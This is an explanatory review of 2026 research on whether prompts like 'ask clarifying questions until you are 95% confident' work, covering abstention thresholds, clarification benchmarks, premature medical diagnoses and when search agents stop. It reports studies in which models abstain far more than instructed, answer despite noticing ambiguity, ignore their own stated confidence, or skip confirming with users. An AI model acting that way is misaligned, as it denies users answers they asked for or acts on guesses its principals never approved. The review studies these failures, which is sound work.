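Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, so in the third phase the researchers steered Gemma. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They then steered it on 500 other questions, using the difference between its average activations on the two sets as the direction.

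Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered changed much less, from 59.2% with the low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the high-confidence steering.

The direction may represent more than confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the best answer with option 5, the option to abstain, so the direction could partly represent choosing that option. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from option 5 to the real answers. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so a large enough shift of this kind is itself a decision to answer.

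A later experiment partly answers this objection. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) extracted a direction for stated confidence from Gemma 4's activations before abstaining had been mentioned. Steering along that direction still changed the model's later decisions. The paper also found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right, and that this holds in reasoning models too.

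### The rule GPT-4o followed

The fourth phase is the closest to a prompt that contains "95%". The model had to rate privately, from 0 to 100, the probability that an all-knowing judge would mark its answer correct. It was told to answer if the rating was above a threshold T and to choose option 5 if it was below. Option 5 now meant asking for the judge's advice. The researchers set T to every multiple of ten from 0 to 100.

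A model that followed the instruction exactly, and whose confidence the researchers had measured exactly, would abstain whenever its confidence C was below T. GPT-4o did abstain more as T rose, but the rule that best fitted its behaviour was quite different. Leaving out a small term for the question's difficulty, it was

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(T − T₅₀) / 31))

T₅₀ = 1.80 × C − 97.6

Here T₅₀ is the instructed threshold at which GPT-4o abstains half the time, and 31 is the temperature, which describes how gradually it switches from answering to abstaining. If its confidence is 80%, T₅₀ is 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46. GPT-4o would therefore abstain half the time when told to answer if it is more than 46% confident, even though its confidence is well above that threshold.

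At 100% confidence, T₅₀ is about 82.4. If the prompt sets a threshold of 95%, then (95 − 82.4) / 31 is about 0.41, and by the first formula GPT-4o would abstain on about 60% of questions where its measured confidence was 100%. This figure is calculated from the fitted rule, since the researchers tested thresholds of 90% and 100% but not 95%.

The rule makes GPT-4o more cautious than its instructions require at every level of confidence. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model following that instruction should never have abstained.

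Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose by only about 1.1 points for every ten points added to the threshold. At that rate, a user who changed "50%" to "95%" would gain about five points of accuracy and lose many correct answers.

### Other models and other wordings

The fitted rules vary widely between models. In the table, the scale multiplies confidence (1.80 for GPT-4o), and the shift is added afterwards (−97.6). A model that followed instructions exactly would have a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and a temperature close to 0.

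| Model | Implicit threshold, no number given | Scale | Shift | Temperature | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46 |
| Qwen 80B | 67.5% | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 74% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54 |

Kumaran and colleagues describe DeepSeek as close to the exact rule. But the figures in the last column, like the paper's own examples, leave out the difficulty term, which is large for DeepSeek. On a question of average difficulty, the paper's coefficients put DeepSeek's T₅₀ at about 96 when its confidence is 80%, so it would answer more readily than the instruction allows. Its high temperature also means its decisions depended only loosely on the threshold.

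Gemma's row comes from a different prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only about a third of the time above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. They used the one that made it abstain on every question, which replaced "if you are less than T % confident" with "Should your confidence be below" and the same number. Since they picked the wording for its effect, the experiment shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not that it will respond to one a user happens to write.

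### Tests on newer models

In February 2026, OpenAI researchers and a colleague ran a similar test on stronger models (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this time without answer options. The prompt stated a threshold t of 0, 50, 75 or 90% and explained the scoring. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned nothing, and abstaining earned t. In every case but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

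The scores also indicate whether the models kept to the threshold. If a model answers a share s of the questions and gets a share a of those right, its average score is

(1 − s) × t + s × a = t + s × (a − t)

A model that always abstains scores the threshold t. To score higher, it has to be right on more than a share t of the questions it answers. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below t. So when instructed to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, they were right on fewer than 90% of the questions they answered. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that this can happen because scoring of this kind rewards a model for abstaining when its chances are poor, but doesn't ensure that it estimates those chances accurately.

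Other recent models hardly responded to the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, that a right answer would gain one point and a wrong answer would lose a stated number of points, up to 100. At a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only above 91% confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% on a set of very hard questions and still answered most of them. Its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

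When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low, all ten models scored better on these questions. GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. Filtering answers this way enforces the threshold but doesn't correct the stated confidence, so some wrong answers still passed and none of the models scored above 0.

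The two experiments may disagree because Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold as a percentage, whereas a model given only a penalty has to work out the threshold. That is probably not the whole explanation, since they also tried penalties on a small scale and saw similar performance. Kalai and colleagues also used their companies' strongest models, while many of the ten models in the other experiment were small or cheap versions. Models released since then may do better on both tests.

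### The number or the words around it

Moon separated the effect of the number from the effect of the surrounding words. The experiment used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the same kind of prompt as Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points. Without it, the higher threshold also made the models abstain slightly less.

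An abstention rate of 91% can't rise much further, but the threshold also had little effect on four other models that abstained on 38 to 66% of questions with the added line. A prompt that allowed the model to abstain without stating a threshold produced an abstention rate of 55%, well above the rate with the 75% threshold and no added line.

Moon argues that a model can follow a threshold only if it can abstain, has a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compares that estimate with the threshold. To test the comparison, Moon supplied the estimate. Each prompt gave the model its own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and a threshold, and the model had to give the answer or abstain. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the model should answer under a threshold of 50% and abstain under one of 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring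 the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 model versions averaged 0.037. Some versions also relied partly on their own estimates of whether the answer was right, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the comparison.

Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test, but raising the threshold still barely changed how often it abstained from answering questions. A model can therefore be fairly good at comparing two percentages but not compare them when it decides whether to answer.

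Training helps somewhat. After Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 17% of questions at a 30% threshold and 31% at a 50% threshold, although a higher threshold shouldn't lead to more answers. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at a 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93% of questions. Terven and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B for respecting thresholds and found no consistent gain.

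Moon's experiment doesn't settle whether "ask me clarifying questions until you are 95% confident" works in the same way, with "ask me clarifying questions" having most of the effect, because the models could abstain but not ask questions. A user who believes the number matters could try the prompt without it.

### What "95%" does

If a model knew how likely it was to be right and followed a 95% threshold exactly, it would answer only when that likelihood was at least 95%, so its overall success rate would be 95% or higher. None of the models in these experiments came close to that. GPT-4o became more cautious as the threshold rose, and so did the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested, in nearly every case. Others hardly reacted. Writing "95%" instead of "80%" will make some models hold back more often, by an amount that depends on the model and the wording, but it doesn't guarantee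 a 95% success rate.

Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely state a threshold. The popular prompts do state one, but it usually applies to something quite unlike a quiz answer.

### Confident of what?

Kumaran defines confidence as an estimate of the probability that a chosen answer is correct. When GPT-4o's confidence that Sugeno received the award is 80%, a fact determines whether that answer is correct. Researchers can measure calibration and discrimination only where such facts exist.

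"I am 95% confident that I understand what you need" doesn't specify an event that either happens or doesn't. Suppose the model has asked five questions about the workout plan. It might now have a 97% chance of writing a plan that avoids every exercise the user's surgeon has forbidden, a 60% chance of writing one the user accepts without changes, and a 20% chance of writing one the user still follows after a month. A user could mean any of these by "understand". With a 95% threshold, the model should start writing if the user means the first, and ask another question if the user means either of the others. Two models with the same beliefs could therefore both follow the instruction but stop asking questions at different points.

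When people say they are 95% sure they have understood something, the situation usually makes clear which event the 95% refers to. A cook who is 95% sure of having understood "nothing too heavy tonight" expects the host to be happy with the meal. A language model may also infer an event from the context, but the user can't see which one.

A person can be fairly confident of a vague claim, such as that a certain man is tall, without having any test in mind, and a vague threshold could still make a model more careful. But without a way to sort cases into right and wrong, nobody could find out whether the model had kept to 95%, or whether 80% would have served the user better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit to their own results, which come from questions with verifiable answers. They note that the boundary between right and wrong is less defined in open-ended writing or dialogue.

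The choice of event also determines whether questions can bring the model to 95%. In the quiz, the model learned nothing by abstaining, but it can learn from the answer to a clarifying question. If "understand" means being able to write a safe plan, a few questions may be enough, because the user can say which exercises the surgeon has forbidden. But if it means being able to write a plan that will get the user through the October marathon, much depends on how the knee heals, which the user doesn't know either. A model that followed the instruction exactly might then keep asking questions and never write the plan.

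## When models decide they have asked or read enough

A model that has to decide when it understands can start work before the user has said everything important, or keep asking questions long after the answers have stopped helping. Experiments from 2026 found both problems, but more often found models stopping too early.

### What a 13-token request leaves out

People often ask for software in one sentence that leaves out nearly everything a programmer needs to know. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this problem called ReqClarifyBench, which has 341 tasks: 140 games, 101 websites and 100 small apps. For each task, a language model compiled a requirements document from existing material such as project descriptions, scoring criteria and code, and two of the researchers checked it. The documents list an average of 193 separate requirements. A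 model then reduced each document to a request averaging about 13 tokens.

The model under test sees only the short request. It can question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds, decides when to stop, and then writes its own requirements document. GPT-5.6-Sol, also one of the six models under test, plays the user and has the full document to answer from. It plays three kinds of user, based on real conversations between programmers and coding agents. The expert gives precise, detailed answers and keeps the same goals. The vague user speaks in general terms and leaves details open. The third user changes their mind during the conversation.

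Chen and colleagues measured the questions by the share that brought out at least one requirement and by the average number of requirements each brought out. To grade the final document, another model marked each requirement as covered, omitted or violated:

score = (covered − violated) / total

The score runs from −1 to 1. A document that covers 150 of 193 requirements and violates 10 gets 0.73.

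Asking questions helped all six models. Their average score was 0.212 when they wrote the document straight from the request and 0.494 when they asked questions first. GPT-5.6-Sol also built better websites from its own documents when it had asked questions before writing them, scoring 0.659 rather than 0.384.

But the models that asked the most productive questions didn't write the best documents. Only 20% of GPT-5.6-Sol's questions brought out a requirement, the lowest share of the six models, yet its documents scored highest, at 0.727. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest share, 33%, but its documents scored only 0.357. GPT-5.6-Sol's documents were also the best when it asked nothing, so part of its lead comes from guessing well. It may also have interpreted the user more easily because a copy of itself played that role. A model can also be told a requirement and then leave it out of the document.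 When Chen and colleagues ran two of the models inside the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the questions became more productive but the documents got worse.

### What makes the questions stop

The number of rounds depended on the user for most models, but by very different amounts. The table compares the two extremes.

| | Expert user | User who changes their mind | Vague user |
|---|---|---|---|
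| GPT-5.6-Sol: typical rounds | 2–3 | about 6 | 14–15 |
| Requirements per question | 1.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Document score | 0.842 | 0.659 | 0.681 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro: typical rounds | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Requirements per question | 3.51 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Document score | 0.442 | 0.317 | 0.313 |

Gemini got about a quarter as much information from each question to the vague user as from each question to the expert, but it stopped asking at the same point with both. If it had been stopping once it had enough information, it should have questioned the vague user for longer. A habit of asking questions for two or three rounds explains its behaviour better.

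GPT-5.6-Sol questioned the vague user for about six times as many rounds as the expert on the same tasks, so habit alone can't explain the difference. It may have detected that it was still missing a lot of information. Or it may have reacted to the user's manner, because people who give vague answers in its training text usually get more questions.

Multiplying rounds by requirements per question gives a rough comparison of how much a model learned from each user, if we assume that it asks about as many questions per round with every user. For GPT-5.6-Sol the products are 3.5 for the expert, 2.1 for the user who changes their mind and 2.9 for the vague user. They vary much less than the number of rounds does, as we'd expect if the model kept going until it had learned a certain amount. Gemini's products vary more, at 8.8, 1.9 and 2.1. GPT-5.6-Sol's documents were still clearly worse for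 the two difficult users, so it wasn't waiting until it knew each user's requirements equally completely. With users who changed their minds, new requirements often emerged only after several rounds, and a model that had already stopped would have missed them.

These results can show whether a model follows a fixed habit or responds to the user, but not whether it responds to the user's manner or to the information the user provides, because the vague user both sounded vague and revealed less. Separating these two explanations would require a user who rambles but eventually provides everything the expert does, or one who sounds precise but withholds most of that information.

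Chen and colleagues also didn't make any model stop earlier or later than it did on its own, so we don't know whether ten more rounds would have helped Gemini. More questions don't always help. In the software tasks of *Asking What Matters* (2026), as models asked more questions, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of them.

### When "enough" has an exact definition

A list of 193 requirements is still one reconstruction of what somebody wants. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, used problems in which researchers can calculate exactly when a model has enough information. They count information as sufficient once every possibility that fits it gives the same answer. If Ω is the set of situations that are still possible and Y(ω) is the answer in situation ω, the model should stop when

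Y(ω) is the same for every ω in Ω

In one of their examples, the model has to identify an animal and knows only that it can swim, so it could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If the model asks whether the animal has gills and the answer is yes, it can stop, because only the shark has them. If the animal is a penguin, the model also has to learn that it lays eggs and has feathers, so in the worst case the problem is missing three facts.

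Huang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on logic, mathematics, gene regulation, medical guidelines and guessing games. In the logic problems, the models said nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They also often answered before they had enough information. The same models solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so they failed because they could not collect those facts themselves.

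Persistence mattered more on harder problems. When one fact was missing, models that took more turns were only slightly more likely to end up with enough information (a correlation of 0.19). When more facts were missing, the correlation rose to 0.66. A poor first question usually did little harm if the model asked a better one next.

Telling a model to keep asking questions therefore addresses a real weakness. But if the model detects only one of two missing facts, it may ask one question and sincerely report that it has everything it needs.

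### Learning when to stop

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tried to train a model to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewarded the small open model Qwen3-8B for recovering them from a simulated user. Under their method, a question's value is how much its answer is expected to improve the result. When the model had to ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% afterwards.

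When the trained model could decide when to stop, it asked about two fewer questions on average. Another version, trained with users who could run out of patience, asked almost five fewer. Recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points across the conditions, but the drop was no longer statistically clear once the researchers adjusted for the number of questions. The models still asked good questions but didn't ask enough of them. This isn't too surprising, since both versions trained with the number of questions fixed in advance and never practised deciding when to stop.

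The researchers had hoped that training a model on impatient users would teach it to ask its most valuable questions first, but this didn't clearly work. In tests with impatient users and a fixed number of questions, the version trained on impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained on patient users.

They then had 76 people recreate a picture with the model trained on patient users and with the untrained one. The model kept asking questions until the person chose to stop or it reached the limit of 15. People answered 2.8 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one, and the trained model's pictures came closer to the target. Its questions were about 21 words longer, which partly offsets the benefit of asking fewer. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough.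 If so, the user can judge when to stop, which the model does badly.

Training a model to keep going can also make it worse at stopping. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), every training method involved a trade-off between asking more when the task was unfinished and stopping when it was done.

### Noticing a gap without asking about it

Models sometimes recognise that a request is unclear and answer it anyway. In *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, models often recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to respond, none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. Giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less. These models are old, and newer ones may ask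 more readily.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether models could detect goals that a user had left unstated. For example, someone who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent may assume that it will use a credit card at the end of the month. If the chatbot instead pays at once from an almost empty account, it follows the instruction but causes an overdraft. The tests themselves were formal planning problems, in which the models saw the user's plan and had to name all of the user's goals. None of the four models asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence about how they behave in conversation, because the prompt directly asked for the list of goals. When told to ask questions first, the models did much better on some kinds of problem.

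A model's confidence may not reveal the gap either. The same summary describes an experiment by Wagner on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their confidence helped predict whether an answer was right but was "nearly blind" to whether the question could be answered at all. The unanswerable questions contained false assumptions rather than missing details, so the result may not apply when details are missing. If it does, a model could be 95% confident in its workout plan without having been told about the user's knee.

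### Diagnoses that come too soon

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis before they have enough information. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for it by showing each one a multiple-choice question and then revealing the patient's details one piece at a time. The prompt told the models to wait if they had too little information, an instruction quite close to "continue until you understand". Across 1,035 cases, more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns.

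Some models waited much longer than others before answering. In cases with nine turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered after 6.5 turns on average and was right 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.5% when it was given the whole case at once. GPT-5-mini answered after 3.7 turns, and its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 80.4%. Med42-70B, a medical model, always answered on the first turn, and its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 40.7%.

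However, the prompt also let models change their answers later. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.5% of the time and its final answers 94.8%, almost the same as when it saw everything at once. It may have treated its first answer as provisional, as a doctor might. Going back can be harder for a coding agent that has started changing files based on a first guess.

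Laboratory results seemed to prompt models to answer. When GPT-5-mini received them on the second of ten turns, it gave its first answer on that turn in 75% of cases. When they came on the fifth turn, only 13.9% of first answers came on that turn. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the model had often answered before the fifth turn. Its first answers were right about 77% of the time regardless of when the results appeared, so the results may have led the model to answer sooner without making it less accurate.

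Human clinicians can commit early too. *DoC* (2026) compared one clinician with a model trained to choose between waiting and diagnosing, on 60 simulated emergency conversations. The clinician first named a diagnosis after about 19% of the conversation and was right 68.3% of the time. The model waited slightly longer, until 22%, and was right 75% of the time. The clinician improved more over the rest of the conversation and was right 90% of the time by the end, compared with 80% for the model.

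In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five models medical exam questions and removed the correct answer from half of them. The models could abstain, but on the altered questions they chose an option about 70% of the time. This tests whether a model notices that no option fits, which is different from noticing that it should ask the patient a question.

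Their second, more relevant test included 181 health questions that lacked important context but gave no sign of danger. The models answered between 73% (GPT-5.4) and 96% (DeepSeek R1) of these without asking for more information. When questions lacked context but showed signs of an emergency, the models responded with too little urgency in only 5 to 36% of cases. Handler and colleagues conclude that models react much better to visible danger than to missing information. But the basic prompt asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which discourages questions, so the 73 to 96% range probably overstates how often models would answer without asking in ordinary use.

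They also tried a more cautious prompt, which on the exam questions told models to abstain unless they were highly confident. The rate of choosing an option when none was right fell from about 70% to 48%, and four of the models lost almost no accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3's rate fell most, from 75% to 29% on one exam, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. On the health questions, the prompt told models to express uncertainty but didn't tell them to ask questions, and premature answers fell by only 4 to 8 points.

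### Reading and searching

An agent that reads or searches also has to decide when it has enough, though it can fetch more material without bothering the user. It often stops too soon. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write documentation, cites an earlier finding that in 76.5% of runs, search agents answered before they had sufficient evidence. It also cites a finding that models could rely on superficial signs, such as the number of turns, instead of checking whether they had found the decisive fact. A model that does this might read for a plausible length of time and then say that it understands.

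Agents can also go on too long. In an example from *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent found the right answer at step 7, then ran more than ten more searches. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, kept trying to verify every part of an answer until it reached its 200-step limit without giving one. Some extra checking is reasonable, since even a right answer may need more evidence to confirm it.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) investigated whether agents search badly because they misjudge what they find or because they don't act on their judgements. The agents judged correctly whether search results were useful, but mostly didn't stop more often after a run of only useless results than after a run that included something useful, as they would have if they had used those judgements. A larger open model, a reasoning mode and an agent trained for search largely failed in the same way, and only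 Claude Sonnet 5 partly succeeded without prompting.

Adding information to the prompt didn't fix this. When the researchers told agents that they could answer from memory, some stopped earlier, but they did so regardless of the evidence. Agents didn't stop in response to a running count of useless results, and they followed a written stopping rule only partly at best. So an agent told to read until it understands may correctly judge that the last six files were irrelevant and still open a seventh of the same kind.

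*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes the opposite problem. A research agent tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. A paragraph encouraging it to draw on ideas from other fields changed where it began, but it still stopped early. It continued only when a separate program blocked it from finishing. In one run, the extra search tested the agent's answer more thoroughly but didn't change it.

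### The missing comparison

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested the effect of a stopping instruction by giving agents the same tasks with and without permission to stop. Its 97 data-analysis tasks include points at which an earlier step has failed and the agent should stop. With permission, OpenAI's Astra made the right choice at an average of 10 of 16 matched decision points, up from 2.3 without it, and rewording the instruction made little difference. But Astra also stopped in some cases where it should have continued. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly responded to permission. It did better with a prompt that spelled out the conditions for continuing, stopping in 44% of the cases where it should have. The same prompt made Astra stop wrongly more often than permission alone did. Even with permission, 12 of the 13 agents recognised fewer than half of the points at which they should have stopped.

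An instruction can therefore change when a model stops without making it better at judging when to stop. "Until you fully understand" could shift the timing in the other direction, making the model start work later whether or not it is missing information.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives models the same task with and without "until you fully understand". Fang and colleagues told every model to wait for enough information, so they had no group without the instruction. Chen and colleagues let the models decide when they had enough information and varied the user. Handler and colleagues' cautious prompts were about abstaining and expressing uncertainty, not asking questions.

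Researchers could run the missing experiment on ReqClarifyBench, which already has simulated users and a list of what each wants. One group of models would get the request alone, a second would also get "ask me clarifying questions", and a third would get "ask me clarifying questions until you fully understand". The second group is needed because Moon's experiments on abstaining found that the wording around a threshold could matter far more than the threshold itself. If the second and third groups asked equally many questions and wrote equally good documents, the last four words would have no effect. If the third group asked more, researchers would still have to check whether the extra questions came in conversations where requirements were missing or were spread evenly across all conversations.

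## Conditions that can be checked

People rarely understand each other completely, yet they usually know when they can stop asking questions. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how. In one recorded conversation, a speaker called Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Clark and Brennan think Alan hadn't managed to ask his question the first time, although he had spoken all of it, because Barbara hadn't understood him. When she answered no, he had evidence that she now understood the question.

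Clark and Brennan write that understanding "can never be perfect", so a speaker and listener try only to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion, and whatever meets it becomes part of the pair's common ground.

The criterion requires enough understanding for a given purpose, much as Kelp's account does, whereas the popular prompts require the model to understand "fully". Friends gossiping need only the gist, but someone taking down a telephone number needs every digit. In one study of calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Similarly, a model writing a workout plan needs the surgeon's exact list of forbidden exercises, but only a rough idea of which ones the user enjoys.

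The user and the model may also set different standards for understanding. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who teaches his five-year-old son a game and keeps testing him long after the boy thinks he has understood. "Continue until you fully understand" leaves the model, like the boy, to decide when it has understood. The user can judge this better, because the user knows what the request meant and will have to deal with the results of the plan.

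Two people can wrongly believe that they understand each other, so their evidence matters. A nod shows only that the listener *thinks* they have understood. A fitting reply is stronger evidence, because someone who had misunderstood would probably have said something else. When a model writes "I now fully understand", that is no better evidence than a nod. A checkable condition requires something that the user or a program can inspect.

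### Restating and predicting

The simplest check is for the model to restate the request and the user to confirm it. This works best if the restatement is more specific than the original. In another of Clark and Brennan's conversations, one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park" and the other asks whether that means Joe Wright. If a user asks for "a plan that is easy on the knees", a model that repeats the phrase shows only that it has kept the words, while one that writes "no jumping, no lunges, and cycling instead of running" gives the user specific points to confirm or reject.

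*HiddenLens* (2026) describes how this check fails when statements are vague. Everyone on a software project can agree that the system "shall respond quickly" while each imagines a different speed.

Users may also notice a mistake without saying what would correct it. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people play a user who needs a plan, such as a delivery schedule, and knows facts that the model doesn't. When the model proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would have fixed it, even though that fact was in their notes. A simulated user left it out 7% of the time. The participants may have been less forthcoming because they were following a rule to answer only questions about specific things. A numbered restatement should help, because the model can use even a reply like "4 is wrong"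 to choose its next question.

It is harder for a model to predict the user's answers to questions nobody has asked yet. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. A model questioned a simulated client for as long as it chose. The researchers then started two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the model wrote the software, and in the other, it answered about five questions on what the client wanted, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. The runs had to be separate because the model would have learned from a question about refunds that refunds mattered.

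The nine models earned 72 to 88% of the marks for their answers. When a model had answered correctly about a requirement, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 34 to 68% when the answer was wrong. A wrong answer is therefore a good reason to keep asking, while a correct one is reassuring but doesn't guarantee working code. For 6 to 8% of requirements, the model answered correctly but its code still failed, which resembles Potemkin understanding.

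Models also answered incorrectly on 3 to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. A checklist of the facts a model had collected would not have revealed these misunderstandings.

Li and colleagues could write good questions because they had the complete requirements. An ordinary user doesn't have them, but can ask the model to describe a few situations that haven't come up and predict what the user would want in each. Someone with a bad knee may never have considered what to do if it swells in the second week, but would probably recognise a bad answer. However, the model may choose situations where the right prediction is obvious.

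### An empty list of questions

Another condition is that no question remains open. Matt Pocock's grill-me, an instruction file for AI agents, moved towards this condition during 2026. The version in *My 'Grill Me' Skill Went Viral* (Pocock, 2026) had the model interview the user relentlessly "until we reach a shared understanding", which is hardly more definite than "until you fully understand".

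By August the method had a more exact ending, which Pocock describes in *The /grilling Skill* (2026). The model maps the plan as a tree of decisions, some of which depend on others, as when the user has to decide between training at home and at a gym before choosing equipment. The model first asks about every decision that doesn't depend on an open one. The answers make new questions possible, and it asks those in the next round. Thirteen questions typically take about three rounds. When no decision is left, the model starts work only after the user confirms that the user and model understand each other. The current instruction, in skills.sh's *grilling*, still begins with "shared understanding" but now also sets out the tree and the rounds.

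Asking questions in rounds suits a typed conversation because, as Clark and Brennan point out, people try to do more in each turn when switching speakers takes effort. The user can also inspect the list, since each decision on it is either settled or open. Pocock separates these decisions, which only the user can make, from facts that the model should look up itself.

The weakness is that the model draws up the list. Pocock acknowledges that the model chooses its questions by judgement and doesn't compute them from an actual graph. An empty list therefore means that the model has no more questions it considers worth asking, but it may have missed a great deal. The one-sentence requests in ReqClarifyBench, for instance, stood for an average of 193 requirements each.

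Tang and colleagues found that models are poor at working out which questions belong on such a list. Each of their 43 tasks included hidden facts that changed the best plan, and most also included facts that sounded just as important but made no difference. In one task, which was to plan rides for two vehicles, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changed the best plan, but the second's 10:40 deadline did not. Three of the four models asked questions regularly, and before proposing a plan they learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the facts that only sounded important.

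GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but its first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks, even though it asked about eight questions per task. When the researchers supplied all the facts, its plans were nearly perfect, so most of its failures came from facts it hadn't found out. On the larger tasks it asked more questions, about 11 on average, but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. However, the simulated user refused to answer general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real person might well have answered.

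Pocock also reports that weaker models sometimes skip the confirmation and start building after a couple of questions. In *The /grill-me Skill* (2026), Pocock warns users against answering "agreed" to forty questions in a row and ending up with a plan that the model wrote. The skill may encourage this, because it has the model recommend an answer to every question so that the user can simply accept it.

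Talking can't settle some questions, such as whether a form should be one long page or three short ones. Pocock advises building a rough version and looking at it. Similarly, a user who can't say how hard a workout should feel could try one session before the model plans the other eleven.

### Agreement between attempts

A user can also test a request without asking the model whether it understands, by giving it the same request in several separate conversations and comparing the results. If the request is "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?", one answer might name Merry Clayton, who sang on the record, and another Lisa Fischer, who sang it on tour. The difference shows that the question has two readings and suggests what to ask. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) recommends this for software, where differences in how the programs behave are a sign that the requirements should be clarified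 first.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports using the method successfully on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. A model translated each requirement into formal logic five times, and for 12 of them the translations differed in meaning. For example, two requirements set limits for the ranges "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200. After clarification, the translations of each requirement agreed. This shows that the model now read each requirement in only one way, but not that this was the reading the machine's designers intended.

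Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement. Suppose that a share ε of a model's attempts would follow a different reading. The chance that k independent attempts all miss that reading is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To bring this chance down to δ or less, we need

k ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

If ε and δ are both 0.05, the right-hand side is about 58.4, so k must be at least 59. It therefore takes 59 matching attempts to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of further attempts would differ. With five matching attempts, the same formula gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% would differ.

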